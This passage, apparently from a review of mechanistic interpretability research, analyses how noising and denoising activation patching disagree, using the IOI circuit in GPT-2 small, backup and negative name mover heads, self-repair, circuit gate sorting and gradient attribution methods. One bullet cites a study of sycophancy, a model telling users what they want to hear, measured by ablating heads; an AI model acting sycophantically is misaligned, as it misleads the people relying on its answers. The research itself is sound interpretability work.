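These averages are precise because there are 1,000 pairs, but PIE varies a lot from pair to pair. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its average.

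### Why the clean run hardly needs its strongest name mover

Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not separate the effects of the different nonlinearities on these scores, so we can only infer which nonlinearity causes a pattern from what the heads do. For the name movers, the best clue is how the negative name movers behave.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7 on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering its logit makes "war" more likely. This suppression reduces the model's loss on web text, even though it lowers the correct answer's logit in the IOI task.

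A head performs copy suppression when earlier components predict a token that already appears in the prompt. The prediction sets the head's query, and the earlier occurrence supplies the matching key. In a clean IOI run, the name movers predict "Mary" and the prompt contains "Mary", so L10H7 suppresses it. When researchers denoise L9H9, they insert its saved output from the clean run into a run on a corrupted prompt. That output still predicts "Mary", but the corrupted prompt contains other names. L10H7 has no "Mary" to attend to, so it doesn't suppress L9H9's contribution to the logits.

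This would explain the large PIE and small NIE. It would also make the negative INT partly a query-key interaction, in which the clean bypass supplies a key that lets later heads counteract the mediator's effect. Freezing the negative name movers' attention patterns while patching L9H9 could test this.

The order of the layers fits this explanation. L9H9 and L9H6 come before both negative name movers, and their INTs are 89% and 144% of the size of their PIEs. L10H0 runs in parallel with L10H7, so of the two it can influence only L11H10, and its INT is 54% of the size of its PIE. But L10H0 also comes before fewer of the other heads and MLP layers, so copy suppression isn't the only possible reason for the smaller share.

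The final normalization probably contributes less. Heads in layer 11, the last layer, have only one MLP layer and the final LayerNorm after them, and the three circuit heads in that layer all have INTs of 0.021 or less. The rescaling that Rushing and Nanda describe multiplies the remaining logit difference, so a 2% change in the divisor changes a logit difference of 3.6 by only about 0.07. The rescaling could matter more for L9H9, which affects the output more than any head in the last layer.

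*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) supports the focus on negative name movers with a different method. It fits a model of the circuit's response to many interventions and tests that model on new ones. Of three interactions between groups of heads, the one between name movers and negative name movers improved the predictions most.

### Early heads need something to steer towards

L5H5's clean output signals that the current name appeared earlier in the sentence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the head's near-zero PIE to the corrupted prompt, which has no repeated name for this part of the circuit to process.

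A second reason is probably that the corrupted prompt normally contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Even if the denoised signal reaches the name movers and changes where they attend, they copy some other name, and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" hardly changes. The patch changes the attention weights, but the value they should select is missing. This is an AND interaction, since the effect needs both the weight and the value, although the experiments did not measure it separately.

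The AND therefore depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of using three new ones, INT became small and the two rankings nearly agreed. But noising then left all four induction heads, which detect the repetition, out of the top 26. One of them, L5H5, ranks second with the three-name corruption.

Ablating heads in pairs shows which ones depend on each other. Each pair combined one of the four S-inhibition heads with one of the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads. All 36 pairs had a negative xINT, ranging from $-0.004$ to $-0.503$. The largest in magnitude was for L8H6 and L5H5. Ablating L5H5 worsens performance by 1.082 in the intact model but by only 0.579 when L8H6 is already ablated, because part of L5H5's signal no longer reaches the name movers.

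Heimersheim and Nanda would call this serial dependency an AND. But as shown earlier, a purely linear chain also has a negative xINT, so we can't infer a nonlinearity from the sign alone.

Aghilar, Roccotelli and colleagues (2026) found the same link in a separate analysis, *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. They took ten heads from the circuit and tested all 1,024 combinations of ablating some and keeping the others. They gave each pair one score for synergy (the heads work together) and another for redundancy (the heads replace each other), rather than a single signed number.

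The strongest synergy was between induction and S-inhibition heads, with a synergy score of 0.383 and a redundancy score of 0.003. The strongest redundancy was between duplicate-token and induction heads, with a synergy score of 0.000 and a redundancy score of 0.226. This matches their roles in the circuit, since duplicate-token and induction heads both signal the repeated name and are therefore alternative sources for the S-inhibition heads, which pass that information on.

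Some influences in the circuit nearly add. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals: which name to avoid and which position to avoid. They patched in outputs from other prompts, in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name:

| | Position signal correct | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **Name signal correct** | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| **Name signal reversed** | 1.77 | −3.16 |

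The second difference of these logit differences is $3.55 - 1.77 + 0.99 - 3.16 = -0.39$, about 6% of the total change of 6.71. Both signals add in the name movers' queries, before the softmax. The softmax could still make them interact, but reversing both signals moves attention from mostly "Mary" to mostly "John", and the two bends of the S-shaped attention curve may roughly cancel over that range, which would keep the interaction small.

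### Harm that depends on other heads

L10H7 and L5H5 both have a positive INT, but for different reasons. L5H5 has almost no effect alone but has an effect with the clean bypass. L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 1.614 alone, but by only 1.249 with the clean bypass.

The reduction may occur because the other negative name mover, L11H10, takes over some of the suppression, though this is also an inference. Removing L10H7 from a clean run strengthens the prediction of "Mary" and gives L11H10 more to suppress, so the removal helps less than expected. No later negative name mover can respond this way when L11H10 is removed, which fits L11H10's INT of only 0.021.

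The cross-interactions distinguish the two kinds of head. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have a positive xINT, from $+0.112$ to $+0.630$. Without L8H6, the harm from L10H7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62, and the harm from L11H10 from 0.83 to 0.41. This is probably because the name movers then predict "Mary" less strongly, so the negative name movers have less to suppress.

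Because L8H6 helps and L10H7 harms, the positive xINT means that L10H7 does more harm when L8H6 is present. Between two helpful components, it would suggest redundancy. The interaction also changes the effect of removing L8H6, which causes a drop of 1.214 in the intact model but 1.844 if L10H7 is already gone, because L10H7 can no longer offset part of the drop by suppressing less.

When researchers ablate all three name movers, L10H7's NIE goes from $-1.249$ to $+0.27$, so the head now helps the right answer. Wang and colleagues had seen the same reversal in its direct effect on the logits.

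The negative name movers contribute to self-repair because they respond to the name movers' prediction. McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and compared each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total change. Without the name movers' prediction, they mostly stopped lowering the logit for "Mary".

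### Which backups actually respond?

A negative INT might seem to identify backups, since it means that a head matters less when the rest of the model is clean. The four backups that behave like name movers all have one. If they replace the name movers, however, removing the name movers should make them matter more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this for all eight:

| Backup | Attends to | INT | NIE, name movers present | NIE, name movers ablated | xINT with name movers |
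|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | "Mary" | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | "Mary" | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| L10H6 | "Mary" | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| L9H0 | "Mary" | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| L10H2 | Both names equally | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| L11H2 | Mostly the first "John" | +0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |
| L11H9 | Both names equally | +0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
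| L9H7 | The second "John" | +0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |

Three of the four backups that behave like name movers hardly respond when the name movers are removed. L10H10 has the most negative INT of all eight backups, but its effect is about the same with or without the name movers. L11H2 and L10H2 respond the most, although their INTs are close to zero. A negative INT is therefore not enough to show that a head is redundant with the name movers.

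L11H2 could have almost no INT and still go from harming the right answer to helping it, because INT uses only the head's saved clean and corrupted outputs. When researchers ablate the name movers, later heads recompute their outputs and may write something new. Only xINT includes this change.

The architecture limits which heads can respond to the removal of the name movers. L9H0 and L9H7 are in layer 9, the same layer as the first two name movers, and heads in one layer run in parallel. No name mover's output reaches them, so removing the name movers can't change their outputs. Their effects could still change through later nonlinearities, but the table shows little change.

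### Removing name movers and backups together

Gong and colleagues measured the redundancy between the groups as a whole. On their prompts, the intact model had a logit difference of 2.57.

| Ablated heads | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The losses nearly add within each group, and the interaction is between the groups. Treating each group as one component gives an xINT of $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = +0.72$. Removing the backups causes a loss of 0.30 when the name movers are present and 1.02 when they are gone, as expected from an OR-like pair.

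The OR is incomplete, because removing all 11 heads leaves about half of the logit difference and the model still gets 71% of the prompts right.

Gong and colleagues also tracked how much each group contributed directly to the logit difference:

| Group | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

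The documented backup heads gained 1.11 and the other 133 heads gained 1.17, so the backups supplied only about half of the compensation from attention heads. The other 133 include the two negative name movers, which probably account for much of the 1.17.

To test whether the backups' response matters, the researchers removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond. The repair therefore relies partly on the backups changing their outputs, not only on later layers using the same outputs differently.

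Softmax attention is a plausible cause of the backups' growth, because removing a name mover changes the queries of later heads at the final position. The backups kept most of their growth when Gong and colleagues froze the normalization, so rescaling is probably not the main cause. The details are still unclear. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) had made the model robust to missing heads, but they did not test this. McDougall and colleagues found that backups use a different mechanism from copy suppression.

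These numbers can't be compared directly with those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Gong and colleagues set a head's output to zero, which also removes information that every IOI prompt shares, such as the fact that the answer is a name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the output with the same head's output on a matched three-name prompt, which keeps much of that information. Gong and colleagues also used a single sentence template for their main tests, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used prompts from the original dataset, which has many templates.

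Wang and colleagues saw a similar contrast in the MLP layers. Performance stayed good when they removed any single MLP layer after the first, but removing all 11 of these layers lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to $-1.1$. This could reflect redundancy, although removing 11 of the model's 12 MLP layers also puts the remaining heads in conditions far from those in training.

### Why removing every head does less damage than removing 26

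Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated the whole circuit at once. The NIEs of the 26 heads sum to 5.66, but ablating them together lowered the logit difference by only 4.75. All the cross-interactions within the circuit therefore sum to about $-0.91$. This total is small because much larger terms partly cancel. The 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head contribute $-3.49$, and the eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover contribute $+2.62$.

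Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 did. The drop was smaller on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the result.

Ablating every head helps explain this result. Only attention heads move information between positions, and the final token, "to", is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. If every head writes its corrupted output, the residual stream at "to" is the same as in the corrupted run, including what the MLP layers add. Ablating all 144 heads therefore reproduces the corrupted output exactly, so 3.68 is the total effect. Nothing in the corrupted prompt favors "Mary" over "John", so the logit difference should end up near zero.

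Ablating only the circuit leaves 118 heads that still receive information from the clean prompt. Without the circuit, they push the logit difference about 1.1 below its corrupted value, towards "John". This may be because "John" appears twice in the prompt, so heads that generally repeat earlier words would favour it, but the experiment doesn't identify the heads responsible.

| | Other 118 heads clean | Other 118 heads ablated | Effect of ablating them |
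|---|---|---|---|
| **Circuit clean** | No loss | Loss of 1.44 | Lowers the logit difference by 1.44 |
| **Circuit ablated** | Loss of 4.75 | Loss of 3.68 | Raises the logit difference by 1.08 |

The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is $-2.52$, the difference between the two effects in the last column (the published averages are rounded). The other heads help the right answer when the circuit is intact and harm it when the circuit is ablated. This sign change doesn't identify a particular nonlinearity, because heads after an ablated circuit head recompute their outputs from a different residual stream.

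The loss of 1.44 also measures how well the circuit works without the rest of the model. It is about 39% of the total effect, while Wang and colleagues measured a loss of 13%. They replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over three-name prompts instead of outputs from individual prompts, and they kept each circuit head only at the token positions where it has a role. The same 26 heads can therefore look like a nearly complete explanation or a partial one, depending on what replaces the other heads' outputs.

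## How common are these interactions, and which nonlinearity supplies them?

The IOI results come from one task in one small model. To see how far they generalize, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by noising (NIE) and by denoising (PIE), and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 when both put the heads in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

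| Task | Difference between clean and corrupted prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | The two names exchange roles | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One gendered word | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The year's last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, three new names | Every name | 0.509 |

The researchers also tested GPT-2 medium and XL and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They left out Greater-Than for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 because these models don't produce a two-digit year ending as a single token. Agreement on IOI and Greater-Than was even lower in larger models. The lowest correlation was 0.15 on IOI, in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 on Greater-Than, in GPT-2 XL. At 0.10, a head's rank under denoising barely predicts its rank under noising. Model size alone doesn't explain these results,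 since GPT-2 XL is larger than GPT-2 medium but had a higher correlation on IOI.

A rank correlation is an imperfect measure of interaction. If INT were exactly half of PIE for every head, the correlation would be 1 despite large interactions. A model with many unimportant heads can also have a low correlation because those heads swap ranks with each other. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads and GPT-2 small has 144, so this reordering could explain some of the drop in correlation in larger models.

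### What counts as a small change of prompt?

The curvature formula predicts better agreement when the clean and corrupted activations are close together. The clearest evidence is the two IOI results, which use the same model and task and differ only in the corruption. Comparisons between tasks are harder to interpret because the output measure and the circuit also change.

The number of edited words predicts this distance poorly. The Greater-Than edit changes only the ending of one year, yet its correlation is about as low as in IOI when every name changes. The correlation depends on how far the edit moves the mediator and its bypass, and on how curved the rest of the model is between the original and edited values.

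This helps explain an early result that seemed to show negligible interaction. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the probabilities of "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and replaced heads' attention weights one at a time. Across the GPT-2 models, the effect of replacing all heads' weights together differed from the sum of the separate effects by only 0.7% to 11.3%.

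Plotting each head's noising effect on each example against its denoising effect gave a best-fitting line with a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, so the two effects were nearly equal on average. Interactions could still occur in individual cases, since the line explained 78% of the variance. The fit is compatible with a rank correlation of 0.603 on a gender-bias task, because a few heads with large effects dominate a fitted line, while a rank correlation counts every head equally.

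In another experiment, Vig and colleagues found what looked like a very large interaction between neurons in GPT-2 small. They changed "nurse" to "man" in "The nurse said that" and measured the ratio of the probabilities of "he" and "she". Over many professions, changing all the neurons at that word raised the ratio by an average of 112.3 times its original value. The effects of changing each neuron separately added up to only 4.0. They concluded that the neurons amplify each other.

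Much of that gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. Effects that nearly add in the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio, could still look strongly super-additive as ratios, because adding to the logarithm multiplies the ratio. Multiplying the ratio by 113.3 takes a total increase of $\ln 113.3 \approx 4.7$ in the logarithm. If many neurons each contribute a small part of that increase, their separate effects on the ratio would also sum to about 4.7. In all five GPT-2 models, the observed sums lie between 2.1 and 6.8, and the logarithms between 4.6 and 5.4. This comparison is only a rough check, because the published numbers are averages over sentences and neurons in successive layers carry some of the same information.

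### Why compiled models are too easy a test

Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 Tracr programs from InterpBench, a collection of models for testing circuit-finding methods. Of these, 99 show essentially no interaction, because each operation reads only the variables it needs. Interaction can arise only if a later operation combines the patched variable with something else that changed, for example by comparing two counts. Even in the other 30 programs, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect.

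On the 99 programs, noising and denoising give the same number for every mediator. A benchmark built from these programs can't show which of the two a method should use, and it can't penalize a method for missing backups or parts that work only together. The other 30 programs would make a more informative test if researchers scored the cases with interaction separately. A high average score over all 129 programs is weak evidence of how well a method would perform on a trained model.

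### Joint ablations in other models

Interactions are concentrated in particular groups of components. Gong and colleagues found that removing a random set of heads from GPT-2 small did about as much damage as the sum of the separate removals, but this was not the case for the name movers and their backups.

Three other studies ablated components together, and each is hard to interpret for a different reason:

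- *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* examines a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that two heads in the first layer caused a summed loss of 2.244 when removed separately, but only 0.732 when removed together. Pairs that combined a first-layer head with a second-layer relay head were roughly additive. The paper calls the first-layer pair redundant. But at least one of its heads must cause a loss of 1.12 or more alone, so removing the other head as well undoes some of the damage. Redundant heads would do the opposite.
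- *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and MLP neurons in medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B the joint effect was 1.806 below the sum, or 24% of it. In the other models the gap was at most 0.36. The paper calls the AlphaMed result redundancy, although the truth tables given earlier associate this sign with parts that need each other. It also comes from a single unreplicated measurement.
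- *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Removing ten heads together had 0.963 times the summed effect for one kind of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times for two others. The measure was KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. Heads that push the logits the same way can therefore exceed the sum even if their effects on the logits add.

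### The Hydra effect

Ablating a component can also change what later layers write. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then compared every later layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit before and after. They held the final normalization factor fixed, so the differences could not come from rescaling.

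Removing an attention layer often caused a later attention layer to contribute more, which the researchers named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also compensated by lowering it less when the attention layer that had raised it was removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, which is the figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite. After ablations in early layers, most of the response came from attention, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from MLP layers.

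The model had been trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although it could still contribute in GPT-2.

Self-repair alone doesn't prove that a nonlinearity is involved. For middle layers, McGrath and colleagues found that compensation rose roughly linearly with the direct effect that the ablation removed. The earlier linear example, in which one layer always offsets half of what another writes, would also produce a linear relationship.

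### Where the repair comes from, and how it changes with size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided repair into separate channels. They used the IOI task and ablated retrieval heads, which attend to the correct name and raise its logit. Their accounting identity is

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose, and $H$ is the drop in the logit difference that actually reaches the output. The other terms are the repair:

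- $R$ is the release from copy suppression: heads that normally lower the answer's logit lower it less.
- $B$ is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- $N$ is the change due to the final normalization.

When researchers removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from other components, 0.32 from weaker copy suppression and 0.14 from normalization. Normalization never contributed more than 0.21 logits, however many heads they removed, and beyond about 140 heads it slightly increased the harm.

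To compare model sizes, they adjusted the ablation in six Pythia models so that each lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. The table splits $B$ into attention and MLP layers, and the last column is $(D - H)/D$:

| Pythia model | $D$ | $R$ | $B$, attention | $B$, MLP | $N$ | $H$ | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
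| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage and ended up slightly better at the task, while the three larger ones repaired less than half. Repair seems to drop abruptly between 1.4B and 2.8B rather than decline steadily. In the small models, the repair came mainly through copy suppression at 410M but through other attention heads at 1B and 1.4B. Some of that difference could come from the method, which labels exactly two heads per model as copy-suppression heads and counts any other such heads under $B$.

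Normalization made up for 1% to 15% of the lost contribution, well below the 30% average that Rushing and Nanda reported. They measured a single logit and capped each token's share. A single logit is usually larger than a logit difference, so the same rescaling increases it more.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models repair more because they have more suppression that can be removed. In Pythia-410M, copy suppression normally lowers the logit difference by about 1.1 logits, or 25% of its clean value, compared with 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the 12B model. They think smaller models favour the answer too strongly in intermediate layers and later correct this. The evidence is a correlation across model sizes and training checkpoints, and the excess in intermediate layers depends on how the researchers read out the prediction.

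The backups in large models can have an effect even when the net response is small. In the 12B model, holding 34 responding heads at their clean outputs raised the harm from 0.58 to 0.88. The net response of all the attention heads was only 0.07, apparently because some heads reduce the damage while others make it worse. Holding the copy-suppression heads as well raised the harm to 1.02, more than the 0.85 that the ablation removed directly.

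The researchers got similar results when they rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits instead of removing the heads. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, and from 41% to 98% between the smallest and largest OPT models (an older family from Meta). The same channels accounted for repair in Llama 3.1 8B, but one model size isn't enough to confirm the trend.

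Large models can show both less repair and the lower rank agreement that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found. Repair compares a head's direct contribution with its effect on the output, whereas INT compares the head's effects in two backgrounds. The effect of a head with little backup can still depend heavily on the rest of the prompt.

### A regression that makes interaction look negligible

The best evidence for nearly additive effects in current models comes from contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to repeat earlier words even when they are irrelevant. For example, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the model gives "Tokyo" a higher probability. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) looked for heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal reduces this tendency. They grouped the heads by whether they matter for all kinds of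 relation, one family of relations, or one specific relation.

They removed every combination of the three groups and measured how much the correct answer rose relative to the distracting one. A regression that gave each group a fixed effect explained 57.2% of the variance, and adding every interaction term raised this only to 57.8%. The increases were similarly small in Mistral-7B (52.3% to 52.8%) and Qwen2.5-7B (55.3% to 56.0%).

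The coefficients of the full regression give a different impression. Removing the groups separately improves the logit difference by 2.49, 0.74 and 0.89, which sum to 4.11. Removing all three together improves it by 5.12. The interaction terms account for the other 1.01, about a fifth of the joint effect. Removing one group matters more when the others are gone, which suggests that the groups can partly substitute for one another in copying the distractor.

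Both results come from the same data. Without interaction terms, the regression assigns each group its average effect over all states of the other groups, which absorbs half of each pairwise interaction. The coefficient of the first group, for example, rises from 2.49 to 2.94. The additive regression predicts a joint effect of 4.85 instead of 5.12, a small error compared with the differences between prompts. Zheng and Shi are right that adding effects predicts these interventions well, but a small gain in $R^2$ from adding interaction terms doesn't mean that interaction is a small share of the effect.

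### Separating softmax, normalization and MLP layers

None of these results divides INT among the nonlinearities. Gupta and colleagues come closest. They separate out the final normalization but sort the rest of the repair by the component that responds, and an attention head's response can come from its softmax, from the normalization before it, or from an MLP layer that changed its input. The freezing experiments described earlier each cover only some of the nonlinearities. Gong and colleagues froze the normalization in the IOI task, and the study of activation plateaus fixed the outputs of attention or MLP layers on a different task.

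A decisive experiment would measure INT for the same mediators and prompt pairs while freezing each nonlinearity after the mediator:

1. For softmax attention, hold every later head's attention weights fixed and let its values change.
2. For normalization, hold every later divisor fixed, including the final one.
3. For MLP layers, hold each gate fixed, or replace each activation function with a straight line that has its slope in the reference run.

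All four runs must use the same frozen values. If each run kept the values from its own prompt, the clean and corrupted backgrounds would still pass the mediator's output through different weights, and INT would not disappear. With everything frozen and the logit difference as the output, the rest of the model is linear apart from constants, so INT must be zero, which gives the experiment a built-in check.

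Researchers could then unfreeze the nonlinearities one at a time and in every combination, which gives eight settings. Each setting takes four runs, for a total of 32 runs per mediator and prompt pair. The amounts measured with only one nonlinearity unfrozen probably wouldn't sum to the full INT, because the nonlinearities also affect each other. For example, an MLP layer can change a query, which changes the attention score that the softmax transforms.

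The reference values also matter, because attention weights frozen at their clean values send information to different places than weights frozen at their corrupted values. Researchers should therefore test both. Freezing also changes the total effect, which they would need to report along with INT in every setting.

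## How can interaction be measured or corrected for?

The test that takes the least compute is to do all four runs that define INT. A researcher who already noises every component has the clean output and one noised output per component. Adding the corrupted run and one denoised run per component roughly doubles the compute, and the researcher can then calculate INT from the outputs.

Running both experiments also finds heads that either one alone would miss. In the IOI scores from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the top-26 lists for noising and denoising contain 19 and 14 of the circuit's 26 heads, but together they contain 23. The other three (the two negative name movers and the backup L11H2) lower the logit difference in both experiments, so they stand out at the bottom of both rankings. The combined list has up to 42 heads, but it's a much better starting point than either ranking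 alone.

This test doesn't identify which components a head interacts with, because INT compares the head with its whole bypass. The methods below are meant to recover some of that information, or to produce a single ranking that accounts for it, without testing every combination of components.

### Sorting connections into gates

Chen and colleagues use the disagreement between noising and denoising as a sorting rule. They run a circuit-finding algorithm twice on the model's edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another's input. One search uses noising and the other uses denoising:

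- If only the noising search keeps an edge, it belongs to an AND gate.
- If only the denoising search keeps it, it belongs to an OR gate.
- If both searches keep it, it belongs to an ADDER gate, whose inputs add.

To check these labels, they removed one or two edges of the same type leading into the same component, 30 times per component, in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They measured the damage by KL divergence. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. These results match the labels, although KL divergence can make additive effects look more than additive, as noted earlier.

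The labels also depend on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps 100 edges and the denoising search keeps only 60, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising list, and the rule will label them AND. Chen and colleagues varied the number of denoising edges from 60 to 140 and found acceptable agreement when the two numbers were about equal, so they use equal numbers throughout. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because an edge just above the cutoff in one search and just below it in the other still gets a gate label, even if its INT is close to zero.

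The proportions of the three types also depend on the search algorithm. A greedy search, which tests edges one at a time, found nearly equal numbers of each, while a method that learns which edges to mask found far more ADDER edges. These counts are therefore poor evidence of how much of GPT-2 consists of gates.

The main purpose of the sorting is to find complete circuits. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own, and complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. A circuit that includes only one input of an OR gate can be faithful but not complete, because the other input maintains the behaviour when the circuit is removed. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one from each AND gate.

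One way to account for interaction when searching for circuits is to add each edge's noising and denoising effects. Removing circuits found this way damaged GPT-2 small more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, on three tasks and at six circuit sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. The gain was largest for edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each edge's effect from gradients. EAP scores each edge with all the others in place, so under noising it misses both inputs of an OR gate.

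The combined searches also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For IOI circuits with 5,000 edges, combining the two directions reduced the average difference by about 127 edges for the greedy search and 510 for the learned mask.

The paper reports no significant difference in faithfulness, which makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better, and describes its contribution as largely theoretical. Its appendix reports an exception for EAP, where noising alone did much worse. The theory predicts the lack of improvement elsewhere, since a circuit with one input from each OR gate is already faithful.

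Gradient-based versions of this method can misestimate interaction. EAP estimates the noising effect from the gradient in the clean run and the denoising effect from the gradient in the corrupted run. In the squaring example, where the true effects are 3 and 1, the gradients give 4 and 0. Their sum is correct, so the combined score is too. But their difference is 4, while INT is 2, because the gradient also changes with the component's own contribution. Sorting edges by these estimates can therefore label a component as part of an AND gate when the downstream function is nonlinear only in that component's own contribution.

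The gates that Chen and colleagues found in the IOI circuit are plausible given the heads' roles. AND gates usually combine heads with different roles, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head, while OR gates mostly combine heads with the same role. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later translated such circuits into logical clauses and used a solver to count conflicts between tasks during fine-tuning.

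### Changing the gradient

Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that, for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position. But it estimates the effect of each change while holding everything else fixed, so it can't track how several patches interact.

Edin and colleagues keep the speed but change what the gradient estimates. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), runs the model normally and makes three changes to the backward pass:

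1. At each softmax, it recomputes the attention weights with the scores divided by a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights more evenly.
2. At each normalization, it treats the divisor as a constant.
3. At each product of two activations, it halves the gradient. The products are query times key, attention weight times value, and gate times linear branch.

The first change raises the softmax temperature to address attention self-repair, in which positions with similar values hide the importance of each other's attention scores. Suppose three positions have scores 6, 6 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. The first two share nearly all of the attention, so the gradient for each of their scores is only 0.0006. If both scores are lowered to 0, the reduction in output predicted from these gradients is 0.007, while the true reduction is 0.332. At a temperature of 2, the third position's weight rises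 from 0.001 to 0.024 and the predicted reduction becomes 0.071, which is ten times larger but still only about a fifth of the true reduction. Edin and colleagues chose this change by experiment rather than deriving it.

The third change corrects the double counting in the earlier example, where the query is $4X$, the key is $5X$ and $X = 3$. The score is the product of the query and key, so its gradient is $4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5 = 120$. This gives an estimated drop of $120 \times 3 = 360$ when $X$ goes to zero, twice the true drop of 180. Halving the gradient makes the estimate correct.

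Halving works here only because $X$ goes to zero. If the corrupted value is 2 instead, the score falls from 180 to 80, a drop of 100. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 120 and the halved one predicts 60, so halving makes the estimate worse. Halving also fails for a component that affects only the query. Removing the whole query lowers the score by 180, which the ordinary gradient predicts correctly, while the halved gradient predicts 90.

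That 90 can still be useful as a share of the joint effect. If the query and key come from different components, each gets 90, and the two shares sum to the 180 lost when both are removed. Halving therefore splits the interaction equally between the two factors, which is one more convention for attributing it. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 is too coarse when a component contributes more to one factor than to the other.

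The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares circuits on several tasks and models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Its CPR score averages how much of the model's performance a circuit recovers, over many circuit sizes. GIM scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for the best version of EAP with integrated gradients (which averages gradients at several points between the two inputs), 0.93 for plain EAP and 0.27 for a random ranking. On IOI in GPT-2 small, exact patching of every edge scored 2.30, slightly above GIM's 2.24.

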